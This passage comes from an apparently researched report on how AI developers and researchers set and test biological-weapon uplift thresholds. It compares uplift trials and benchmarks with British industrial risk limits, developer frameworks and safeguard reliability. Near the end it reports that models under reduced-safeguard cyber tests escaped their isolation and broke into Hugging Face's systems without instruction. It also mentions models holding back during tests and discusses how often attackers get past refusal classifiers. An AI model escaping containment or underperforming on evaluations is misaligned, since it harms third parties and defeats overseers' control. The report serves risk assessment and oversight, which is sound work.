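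If the obstacle is partly wrong designs, a newer, more accurate model could help a great deal even if the user's skill doesn't improve. It would help little if the obstacle were manual skill alone. Hong and colleagues mention that newer specialised systems make far fewer errors in this kind of work, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Novices may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of those with access never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

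Ho and Berg note that a laboratory trial can overstate uplift by supplying equipment that an attacker would have to obtain, and understate it by being too short or by recruiting people less determined than a real attacker. Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and materials, and barred participants from studying the subject between sessions. Nobody knows whether the overstatement or the understatement is larger.

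This contrast means that a 25-point rise in plan accuracy is poor evidence of an equal rise in successful attacks. Claude Opus 4 would have crossed the Berkeley limit on its plan rating alone, even though every participant's plan contained a critical failure and novices using models of its generation did no better at completing the laboratory workflow than novices without them.

Evaluators could count only plans without critical failures. In the acquisition trial, every group would then have scored zero, and the trial would have shown no uplift. But this count might stay at zero until shortly before a model became dangerous, leaving little warning. The average score gives earlier warning, while the number of workable plans is more closely tied to the harm, so evaluators should report both.

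When a model crosses the limit on plan accuracy, the result is best treated as a reason to run a practical test. A poor laboratory result for last year's model shouldn't cancel a warning about this year's. Grading participants' written plans before they enter the laboratory would help show how scores relate to practical success, which the 25-point limit doesn't establish.

### Benchmarks as a first screen

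An eight-week trial is too slow to run for every version of a model, but a benchmark may take only hours. Ho and Berg, of the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed eight developers in June 2025. They found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Ho and Berg regard a low benchmark score as good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score as ambiguous. A model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide anyone through it, but one that answers well may still fail to help a novice. Evaluators can therefore use benchmarks to clear weak models cheaply and run trials only on the rest.

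A benchmark can help rule out dangerous capabilities only while some models still score low on it. Experts average about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Anthropic used that figure as its threshold. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed it by early 2025, and Opus 4.6 scored 48%. Six computational biology tasks remained useful slightly longer. Opus 4.5 passed the lower thresholds on three of them in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 passed all six the following February. Anthropic concluded that its automated benchmarks for the higher of its two biological thresholds were "largely saturated" and could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities.

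Evaluators use "saturated" in two senses, so two reports can seem to conflict when they don't. In May 2025, Anthropic called the virology test saturated because its models had overtaken the experts. A month later, Ho and Berg called the same test an exception to saturation because models were still far from a perfect score. A test on which the best model scores 48% can still show which of two models is better, but it can't show that either is below expert level. Anthropic was still using the virology test in June 2026, according to the list of corrections in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

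The format of a test also affects when it saturates. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, report that OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on an early version of the virology test that asked for a single correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, required every correct answer to each question, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, an improvement that the easier format had not shown.

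A model's benchmark score can overstate or understate how well novices do with its help, so it can't substitute for a measurement of uplift. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and assisted novices 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, assisted novices did better, scoring 28% compared with 21% for the best model alone.

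### What outsiders can check

More broadly, Ho and Berg complain that readers have to take most of these results on trust. Developers rarely explain their private tests in enough detail for anyone to know what a score means, and they have a commercial reason not to look too hard for danger. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk. Results are also hard to compare across companies, because hardly anyone runs one developer's private test on another's model.

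Ho and Berg conclude that the evidence doesn't strongly show that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but doesn't rule it out either. The laboratory trial has since addressed part of their criticism by testing practical skill, but not their point about infrastructure, because participants didn't have to find a laboratory. Ho and Berg suggest running such trials regularly, perhaps every six months, instead of for every release.

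The STREAM standard deals with the missing detail. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society, and drew up a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. It asks developers to explain, among other things:

- which threat the test is relevant to, and what result would rule a capability in or out
- how many questions there are and who or what grades the answers
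- which version of the model they tested, and with which safeguards
- how uncertain the score is and how well people do on the same test

Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report included a sample question or specified what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but not the experts' score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' score but not confidence intervals.

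A report can satisfy STREAM and still describe a bad test, because the standard covers only the quality of reporting. Its checklist applies only to benchmarks, though an appendix gives preliminary guidance on uplift trials. The Berkeley levels depend most on evidence from these trials, so trials need a checklist at least as strict. To tell whether a model had crossed the 25-point limit, a reader would need each group's size and average score, the uncertainty in the difference, the range of the scale, and the score of human experts on the same task.

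Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed grading guide for a weapons plan could help someone write such a plan. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give such material to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body in the report. Developers can publish the range of a scale and the meaning of "plus or minus 13", because neither would help an attacker.

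## Checking the levels against what regulators call intolerable risk

A trial can show that a model raises novices' success by 25 points, but not whether a rise of that size makes the risk intolerable. Safety regulators had to answer a similar question about chemical plants and nuclear power stations long before AI developers did. Great Britain's regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explained its answer most fully in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

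### Three regions of risk

HSE sorts hazardous activities into three regions:

- **Unacceptable:** HSE rules the activity out whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity.
- **Tolerable:** people put up with the risk for the sake of benefits such as jobs or electricity. In return they expect operators to assess it properly, review it periodically and keep it as low as reasonably practicable.
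- **Broadly acceptable:** the risk is about as small as those people treat as trivial in daily life. HSE would not usually ask for more, although operators must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

The phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) has a fairly exact meaning. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, applied it to sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations. Operators had to ask what more they could do to reduce the risk and why they had not done it. They had to adopt any sensible measure unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

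HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. For risks near the top of the tolerable region, the guidance included a suggested limit on spending of ten times the benefit, so an operator might have to spend up to £16.5 million on a measure that would prevent one death on average. In the unacceptable region, the operator had to reduce the risk almost regardless of cost.

The three regions combine three ways of judging risk, each of which HSE considers inadequate alone. The first sets a fixed limit on risk because everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, but HSE is concerned that regulators then base decisions on unrealistic worst cases. The second compares costs with benefits but sets no upper limit on risk, so a valuable enough activity could justify any danger. The third requires the most advanced safety technology everywhere, which would hold a furniture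 factory to the hygiene standards of a medicines factory. HSE relies on the fixed limit in the top region and mostly on costs and benefits in the other two, with technical standards as a supplement in all three.

AI policy contains versions of all three. The Berkeley threshold is a fixed limit. A regulator who weighs a model's medical uses against its dangers is doing a cost-benefit analysis. A company that prescribes a standard set of protections for each capability level is following a technical standard.

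### HSE's numerical limits

HSE gives numbers only for risks of death:

| Boundary | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Between broadly acceptable and tolerable, for any individual | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death per year |
| Between tolerable and unacceptable, for a worker | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| Between tolerable and unacceptable, for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Between tolerable and unacceptable, for a large accident | 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people |

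The limits for individuals are a poor guide to mass-casualty attacks. Suppose an attack that kills 10,000 people happens once every 1,000 years in a country of 60 million. The average person's risk of dying in one is about 1 in 6 million per year, which counts as broadly acceptable. The limit for large accidents exists because a society may refuse to accept an event that hardly affects the average person's risk of dying. The attack is intolerable by that limit, because it happens five times as often as HSE would allow for an accident that kills only 50 people.

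The figure of 1 in 5,000 came from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a cluster of hazardous industrial installations stood close to people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE based its limit on that judgement. Like the 25-point limit on uplift, the figure is a matter of judgement, but elected politicians had at least considered the risk behind it.

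HSE's inspectors also needed limits for accidents of other sizes, so they assumed that an accident ten times as deadly should be ten times as rare. This gives limits of 1 in 50,000 per year for 500 deaths and 1 in 500,000 per year for 5,000 deaths. They had also used an index that gave extra weight to large accidents, but after research cast doubt on that weighting, HSE preferred to guide decisions by the average number of deaths expected per year.

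These limits are less strict in practice than the word "unacceptable" suggests. HSE calls them guidelines that people should interpret with common sense. The guidance for chemical sites described societal risk above the limit as uncomfortably high, but HSE's policy at the time was not to enforce reductions where societal risk was the only problem. It expected operators to make cheap improvements voluntarily and hoped they would make larger ones when they replaced old plant.

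### Whether any benefit can justify an intolerable risk

Raman and colleagues claim that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, which is close to HSE's rule for the unacceptable region. But HSE allows for "exceptional reasons" and accepts that a society may tolerate different risks in peace and in war. If a model over the Berkeley limit offered the quickest route to a vaccine during a pandemic, a government could consider a temporary exception under HSE's rule but not under the Berkeley rule. Such an exception is reasonable if a public authority grants it, but a developer that could grant its own exceptions would always have a reason to do so.

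A larger difference is what puts an activity over the limit. HSE considers how likely an accident is and how many people it would kill, with the site's precautions in place. Raman and colleagues consider how much a model helps, and they want some thresholds to ignore safeguards because users can easily get round them. Their limit measures risk only indirectly and is set cautiously, so some models that exceed it will pose a risk that HSE would call tolerable. Refusing to consider the benefits of those models is the kind of mistake HSE associates with decisions based on worst cases. An absolute rule is therefore easier to defend when it is based on a well-estimated risk than when it is based on a test result.

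The lower Berkeley levels don't match HSE's regions exactly either. Raman and colleagues want developers to respond to detectable help with more testing and work on safeguards. That is closer to the duties that come with a tolerable risk than to the broadly acceptable region, where a regulator would usually leave the operator alone.

### From uplift to yearly risk

Comparing the 25-point limit with HSE's figure requires converting uplift into risk:

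added attacks per year = attempts per year × rise in the probability of success

expected deaths per year = added attacks per year × deaths per successful attack

When the first result is small, it is also approximately the added probability of a successful attack in a given year. Suppose somebody makes one serious attempt every ten years, and a model raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds by 25 percentage points. The added risk is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, or 2.5% per year, equivalent to one additional successful attack every 40 years. HSE's limit for an accident with 50 or more deaths is 0.02% per year, so the model adds 125 times the risk HSE would tolerate from an industrial site.

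The second formula's result depends heavily on the size of the attack. If each successful attack kills 50 people, the model adds an average of 1.25 deaths per year. If each kills 5,000, it adds 125. The model would also exceed HSE's limit by a much larger factor, 12,500, because the inspectors' rule allows an accident of that size only once in 500,000 years.

To stay within HSE's figure for 50 deaths, the model could raise the chance of success by no more than 0.2 percentage points. No realistic trial could detect such a small rise. If a quarter of the control group succeeds, a trial would need about 740,000 people per group, by the formula in the previous section, whereas the largest public laboratory trial had 153 participants in total.

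The rate of one attempt every ten years is a guess, and estimates of such rates are scarce and disputed. Gryphon Scientific, whose contested estimate for laboratory accidents came up earlier, also estimated that malicious theft of pathogens could occur once every 50 to 200 years. According to Raman and colleagues, critics disputed that range too. A theft from a laboratory is not the same as an attempt by a novice with a chatbot, but the range can serve to test how sensitive the result is:

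| One serious attempt every | Added risk from a 25-point rise | Multiple of HSE's figure | Rise that HSE's figure would allow | People per group needed to detect that rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.5% per year | 125 | 0.2 points | about 740,000 |
| 50 years | 0.5% per year | 25 | 1 point | about 30,000 |
| 200 years | 0.125% per year | 6 | 4 points | about 1,900 |
| 1,250 years | 0.02% per year | 1 | 25 points | about 55 |

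A limit of 25 percentage points on the success of a whole attack would satisfy HSE's figure only if serious attempts happened no more than once every 1,250 years. The Berkeley rule would allow a model that added 24 points. At one attempt every ten years, the added risk would be 120 times HSE's figure. Raman and colleagues describe their limit as conservative, but by the chemical industry's standards it is conservative only if attempts are extremely rare or something else prevents most of them from succeeding.

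### How far the comparison holds

HSE's figure applies to one industrial activity, and HSE warns that it may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. A deliberate attack is at least as different. Operators can estimate how often a valve fails from records of past failures, but nobody has comparable records of people who tried to build a biological weapon with a model's help.

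It is also unclear whether to compare a model to one site or to a whole industry. If 125 chemical plants each had a risk that HSE regards as just tolerable, their combined risk would be 2.5% per year, the same as that of the model in the example. One could argue that a model deserves a larger allowance than a single plant because people all over the world may use it. But HSE counts a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods, as one activity if its risk is assessed as a whole. A model that one company controls fits that description fairly well, however many people use it.

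The example also assumes that the 25 points apply to the whole attack, but the Berkeley test applies to any relevant stage. In the earlier example of a four-stage attack that succeeded 0.5% of the time, a 25-point rise at the easy opening stage added only 0.25 points to the overall success rate. At one attempt every ten years, that is 1.25 times HSE's figure. The same rise at the hardest stage added about 3.1 points, or nearly 16 times the figure. Two models that both just reach the Berkeley limit can therefore differ more than tenfold in the risk they add.

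Effective safeguards reduce the risk further. In the main example, they would have to block the model's help in at least 99.2% of attempts to bring the added risk down to HSE's figure. That is hard to achieve against attackers who can try again, and impossible if users can remove the safeguards.

A model may also change how many people try an attack, which an uplift trial can't measure because the organisers tell every participant to try. Suppose attackers succeed 20% of the time without the model and 45% with it.

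| Effect of the model | Attempts | Chance of success | Successful attacks per year | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | One every 10 years | 20% | 2% | – |
| Better success only | One every 10 years | 45% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| More attempts only | One every 5 years | 20% | 4% | 2% |
| Both | One every 5 years | 45% | 9% | 7% |

In the third row, the model gives no uplift, but it adds nearly as much risk as a 25-point rise because it doubles the number of people who try. A model could instead reduce that number if attackers feared that the provider was monitoring their conversations. People who try only because of the model may be less capable than those who would have tried anyway, so doubling the attempts may not double the successes.

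The comparison shows that a model just below 25 points could still pose a risk that other industries would have to reduce, but too many of the inputs are uncertain to set the right limit at 0.2 points or any other number. The Berkeley limit makes more sense as a point by which strong safeguards must be in place than as a level below which a developer need not reduce the risk further.

### Stating the limit as risk or as capability

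The calculation also shows why researchers disagree about how to state a limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first define how much risk is too much, for example by capping how far a model may raise the likelihood of a cyber attack that causes a given amount of damage. Companies would then use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

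In the example, the regulator might adopt HSE's 1 in 5,000 per year in the first step. In the second, it would divide that by the rate of attempts to get a limit of 0.2 points. The third step would then fail, because no trial can check that limit. The regulator would have to choose a higher limit that trials can measure and require enough safeguards to make up the difference. This would still be better than choosing 25 points directly, because the regulator would know how large the difference was.

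The limit also has to reflect how much of the danger an assessment covers. Raman and colleagues adopt the rule from Koessler's paper that a threshold should be stricter if an assessment considers fewer scenarios or a shorter period. Suppose a government accepts a total added risk of 1 in 5,000 per year from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks together. If it divides that risk equally among the four, the limit for a developer that has assessed only biological attacks is 1 in 20,000 per year. A limit for one month has to be about a twelfth of the yearly limit.

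Raman and colleagues reply that the estimates are too uncertain to produce a clear line. The top of Gryphon's range for accidental pandemics is 23 times the bottom. Capability thresholds, which are prominent in company frameworks, avoid the accumulated uncertainty of likelihood estimates, but Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. They recommend using several criteria together when a single measure is hard to quantify. Ideally, they too would like developers to add likelihood estimates and state explicitly how much risk is acceptable.

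HSE met the same objection in its earlier work on nuclear power. It acknowledged that many experts thought quantifying risk was too uncertain, and too difficult for most people to grasp. It published its account anyway because it believed the public ought to know about important industrial risks and how operators control them.

In the table of attempt rates, the allowed rise varied from 0.2 to 4 points as attempts went from one every ten years to one every 200. That range is too wide to choose a limit from with confidence, but every value in it is far below 25 points. Anyone defending 25 points as a limit on the success of whole attacks has to argue that attempts are much rarer than one every 200 years, that HSE's figure is too strict for AI, or that safeguards will stop nearly all attackers.

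HSE has itself used measurable substitutes where it couldn't estimate risk. In 2001 it limited how much of a hazardous substance workers could breathe in, because researchers often couldn't work out the probability of disease from a given exposure. Where scientists could identify a safe level, they set a standard at which they expected minimal risk. Other substances, including many that cause cancer, had a maximum that employers could never exceed, and employers had to reduce exposure as far below it as was reasonably practicable.

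A limit on uplift resembles the second kind, since no one has identified an amount of help to weapons developers that is certainly harmless. The exposure rules suggest improving the Berkeley scheme by requiring a developer whose model adds 20 points to reduce that help wherever the cost is reasonable, even though the result is already below 25.

The procedure is also worth copying. There were two committees, each including employers, employees and scientific experts. One considered the scientific evidence, and the other weighed the health risks against the cost of reducing them and recommended a maximum, which then went to public consultation. Koessler and colleagues similarly think that regulators have the most legitimacy to define risk thresholds, and that these thresholds should influence decisions more directly if risk estimates become more reliable.

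### Estimating risk with a Bayesian network

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues in the Berkeley group proposed improving the estimates with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link uncertain factors by probabilities. They criticise companies for using yes-or-no cut-offs that ignore probability, but this criticism also applies to the group's own 25-point limit.

Each factor is a node with a set of possible states, such as "ordinary" and "expert-level" for the quality of a phishing message (one that tricks people into giving up information or access). The probabilities of a node's states add up to 100%. An arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second. Once researchers fill in these probabilities, software can calculate how likely any outcome is and recalculate it when new evidence arrives.

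Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with a threshold for models that change attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond. They break this threshold down into narrower questions and concentrate on phishing. Their diagram includes the model's skill with language and the quality of email filters, and ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email. For evidence, they cite an experiment in which an automated AI system researched its targets and wrote to them. The system persuaded 54% of them to click, which was about the same as human experts achieved and well above the 12% for traditional phishing.

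They don't calculate a final probability from their diagram, but the small network below shows how such a calculation would work. Its click rates come from the experiment, and its filter rates are invented.

| | Ordinary message | Expert-level message |
|---|---|---|
| Gets past the filter | 10% | 30% |
| Recipient clicks if it arrives | 12% | 54% |
| Both happen | 1.2% | 16.2% |

Suppose 20% of an attacker's messages are expert-level without a model and 80% are with one. Then 4.2% of all messages succeed without the model and 13.2% succeed with it. If the employer installs a filter that lets through only 5% of either kind, the attacker's success rate with the model falls to about 2.3%, below the 4.2% achieved with neither model nor filter. The risk from a given capability therefore depends on the defences, which a test of the model alone would not show.

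Researchers can also use the network to infer causes from an outcome. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that an attacker used a model. Learning that a message succeeded under the old filter raises that probability to 76%. Researchers can also change one input at a time to see which matters most. In this example, improving the filters would reduce the attacker's success far more than making the model write slightly worse messages would.

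Where data are scarce, researchers use experts' probability estimates and weight each one as if it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert expects 30% of messages to succeed, and researchers count this as six successes in 20 messages. If 40 of 80 real messages then succeed, the combined estimate is 46 successes in 100. The expert's estimate affects the result less as more real data come in.

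New evidence can change these estimates greatly. Jackson and colleagues mention a 2022 study of AI and phishing in which models matched human experts, with a click rate of 30%, only under optimistic assumptions about the models' progress. The later experiment found a click rate of 54%. A network last updated in 2022 would have seriously underestimated the threat, and Jackson and colleagues warn that keeping one current takes continuing research.

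Some of the evidence is also hard to interpret. An industry group counted 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. AI may have contributed to the increase, but the totals don't show how much, and attackers already had reasons to expand. Jackson and colleagues caution that industry reports may exaggerate threats to create demand for security products, so they recommend combining several kinds of source.

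They also concede that networks often reduce complicated events to success or failure, and that there are no data to check a prediction of intolerable risk against. They suggest indirect checks instead, such as whether specialists find the structure plausible and whether the network would have predicted later incidents. Researchers have used such networks for other rare disasters, including ship collisions and chains of failures in industrial plants.

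Phishing is easier to model than a biological attack because it happens constantly and leaves records. A network for a biological attack would need a node for the number of attempts, and experts would have to fill it with guesses like those in the table of attempt rates. The network would make those guesses explicit and show how much the result depended on them, but it would not make them more accurate.

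It also could not determine how much risk is too much. Jackson and colleagues call that "a societal, not statistical, challenge". They add that public opinion may be slow to influence it, because the people who face the danger do not control the technology. At Canvey Island, ministers took responsibility for saying that a particular risk was just tolerable, and inspectors could then apply the same standard elsewhere. Until governments agree on a similar figure for AI, no one can check even a perfect estimate of a model's risk against an official limit.

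## What developers do when a model reaches a threshold

Because governments have not agreed on a limit, each developer decides for itself how much help is too much and what to do when a model gives that much. The table compares seven developers' thresholds for chemical and biological weapons with the three Berkeley levels. The wording for the first two developers comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. CB-1 and CB-2 are short names for Anthropic's thresholds for known and new weapons. The other rows summarise frameworks that the companies published in 2025 and may have revised since. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

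| Developer and tier | What the model can do | Nearest Berkeley level | What a crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Substantial to severe, no number | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete production without human intervention | None for new threats; severe for unaided production | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
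| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain weapons and deploy them | Substantial to severe, no number | AI Safety Level 3 protections or better |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | None | Equally strong protections across more uses, and advice to policymakers |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Give actors with low to medium resources uplift that adds severe expected harm | Unclear, because the limit depends on harm | Safeguards and a safety case before general release |
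| Meta (2025) | High: significant uplift towards an attack. Critical: uniquely enable one | High near substantial, Critical near severe | High: no release. Critical: a halt to development |
| Microsoft (2025) | Give significant uplift to someone developing a CBRN weapon | Probably substantial, no number | Safeguards before deployment |
| Amazon (2025) | Give material uplift that lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Severe | No deployment without adequate safeguards |
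| xAI (2025) | Answer 1 in 20 or more restricted requests | None, because the limit measures refusals | Better safeguards before deployment |

It is hard to tell how much help would cross most of these thresholds because they contain no number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, objects that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a weapon or 100% of them. No realistic trial would detect an effect as small as one novice in 10,000, while a model that enabled every novice would be providing severe help by any measure.

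The thresholds also differ in which weapons they cover. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its main categories in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It still researches the risks of these weapons and promises stronger safeguards if a model could help develop them. Anthropic's current thresholds mention only chemical and biological weapons. The Berkeley limit covers all four kinds, so a model could exceed it without reaching either company's weapons thresholds.

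Developers use judgement as well as test scores to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI sets scores in advance that indicate a possible crossing, and then an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence. The group can ask for deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies, before making a recommendation to the company's leaders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on each risk report. Both arrangements let people discount a faulty test, but they also leave the decision with companies that want to release the model.

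### New weapons are a different danger from more help

OpenAI's and Anthropic's upper tiers mostly measure something different from the severe level. The Berkeley levels measure how close a model brings novices to expert performance. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team that could use a model instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon. Anthropic is thinking of a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, seeking expertise that perhaps only hundreds of people have. The weapon would have to be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

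A model could therefore cross one tier without the other. If it raised novices to expert level at making a known weapon but gave experts no help, it would cross only CB-1. A specialised design system usable only by trained scientists might cross only CB-2. When a developer announces that a model is below its upper tier, readers don't learn whether the model gives severe help to novices.

OpenAI's Critical tier overlaps with the severe level in one respect. A model reaches the Critical tier if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can produce a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. Anyone with access to such a system would need very little skill, so it would give severe help even if the weapon were already known.

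The CB-2 definition also sets a clearer baseline than Anthropic's older phrase "2023-level online resources". A footnote gives the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023, so a new model's help counts only if it goes beyond what those models could offer.

### Whether safeguards count

The Seoul signatories promised to define risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", which means judging a model with its safeguards in place. Raman and colleagues want some thresholds to ignore safeguards, because safeguards can fail. A model that could substantially help an attacker but refuses nearly all dangerous requests might therefore be acceptable under the Seoul wording and still cross a threshold that ignores safeguards.

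OpenAI combines the two approaches by making two decisions. It first measures capability using a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the highest settings and the best available software around it. It treats the result as a lower bound on what attackers might achieve. If a model holds back during tests, OpenAI plans to overcome that or use a cautious upper estimate instead.

The second decision is whether safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. OpenAI prepares a separate report on the ways severe harm could occur and how well each safeguard works against them. The company can argue that malicious users won't get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. Safeguards determine what OpenAI may do with a model after it crosses the High threshold, not whether it crosses.

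Anthropic also separates the two. Its CB-1 threshold describes what a model can do, while the standard it recommends for the industry is a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The argument has to cover theft of the model's weights as well as ordinary use, because a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

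This arrangement satisfies the Seoul text and answers part of the Berkeley objection. People still disagree about how much confidence to place in the second decision. Suppose a model raises attackers' success by 25 percentage points and its safeguards stop nine attackers in ten. The average rise across all attackers is 2.5 points, which would probably be tolerable under the Berkeley test, but the attackers who get through still gain the full 25 points. If the safeguards stop only half of all attackers, the average rise is 12.5 points.

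Estimates of how well a safeguard works are less reliable when attackers can try repeatedly. If a safeguard blocks 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the provider closes the account after five failures, the chance falls to about 5%, although the attacker may open another account. A developer therefore needs to report how often determined people succeed, as well as how often the model refuses a single request.

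Safeguards can also fail for many people at once. If one attacker finds a way through and shares it, a safeguard that stopped nine in ten attackers may stop hardly any a day later. The model's underlying capability doesn't change so suddenly, which is the best reason to measure it without safeguards. xAI's 2025 limit doesn't account for that capability, because it measures only how often the model answers restricted requests. Two models with the same refusal rate would get the same result, even if a safeguard failure would be far more dangerous with one than the other.

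Deciding whether to release a model based on what it can do without safeguards would be much stricter. Claude Opus 4 exceeded the Berkeley limit for plan quality in 2025, so such a rule could have kept it and many later models off the market. The rule is reasonable for open-weight models, because users can permanently remove the safeguards. For a model that stays on the developer's computers, a better rule would allow release if outsiders have tested the safeguards and the developer can quickly fix them or withdraw the model.

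Measuring capability without safeguards can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI ran cyber tests with reduced safeguards to see everything its models could do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had instructed them to target it. Tests without safeguards therefore need strong containment, especially when a model may be near the upper tier.

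### How reliable safeguards were in 2026

Anthropic expects its protections to keep meeting its own standard for CB-1, but does not guarantee this because attackers continually adapt. It also pays outsiders who find ways around its classifiers. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic finished building an automated system to search for such weaknesses. The goal was to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in its reward programme. Anthropic judged that the system had met this goal after comparing it with the rewards offered between 20 April and 11 September for getting past its biological weapons classifiers.

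This should help Anthropic find weaknesses before attackers do, but it doesn't show that few remain. A better search can find more weaknesses even if the safeguard hasn't become weaker. To judge the safeguard, outsiders would need to know how much effort each successful bypass took, how useful the resulting answers were and how quickly Anthropic fixed the weakness.

A classifier also offers no protection while it is switched off. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, that the company's biological weapons classifiers had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. After finding the gap, Anthropic downgraded a verdict it had published in February. The number of exchanges doesn't show how many were dangerous, since contractors do a lot of ordinary work. But any estimate that assumed the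 classifiers were always running was wrong for those conversations, however well the classifiers performed in tests.

Developers also adjust safeguards to make models more useful. Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It continued to bar work with both civilian and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology. Most of the earlier blocks may have affected harmless questions, so having fewer doesn't necessarily increase the danger. A developer should test the new settings against determined users before relying on safety results from the old ones.

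Monitoring can stop some misuse that gets past refusals. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. Because these users were scientists, the case also shows that a threshold based only on novices is incomplete. It doesn't show what share of such users Anthropic catches, because nobody can count the ones the company misses.

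OpenAI has moved towards relying on several safeguards at once. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI also trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses in which models operate tools. Several layers are safer than one if they fail for different reasons. If the same weakness defeats them all, adding up their separate success rates would greatly overstate the protection.

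### Biological thresholds in practice

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it could no longer confidently rule that out. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, as High for biological and chemical risks. It too lacked definitive evidence that its system could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies added safeguards and released their products.

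Weak tests usually make a model easier to release, because the developer waits for proof that it is dangerous. In these decisions, weak tests led to stronger protections because developers had to act when they couldn't rule the danger out. Precaution worked well here because the required safeguards already existed or were affordable. A developer would be under far more pressure to find a model safe if crossing the threshold meant abandoning it.

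A precautionary decision also gives other companies and governments less reason to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post explaining its rewritten policy, describes a "zone of ambiguity". The company's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

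By 2026, the question was increasingly whether models had reached the upper tier, CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's thresholds, says Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed CB-1, because it could give specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time. Anthropic then judged in June that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, although it acknowledged in the system card that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

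The two statements can both be true because CB-2 requires more than significant help. A model might save a skilled team months of work while the team still needed a leading specialist for the hardest part. It would cross CB-2 only if it could do that specialist's part. The same model might already cross a threshold based on how much faster or more often experts succeed.

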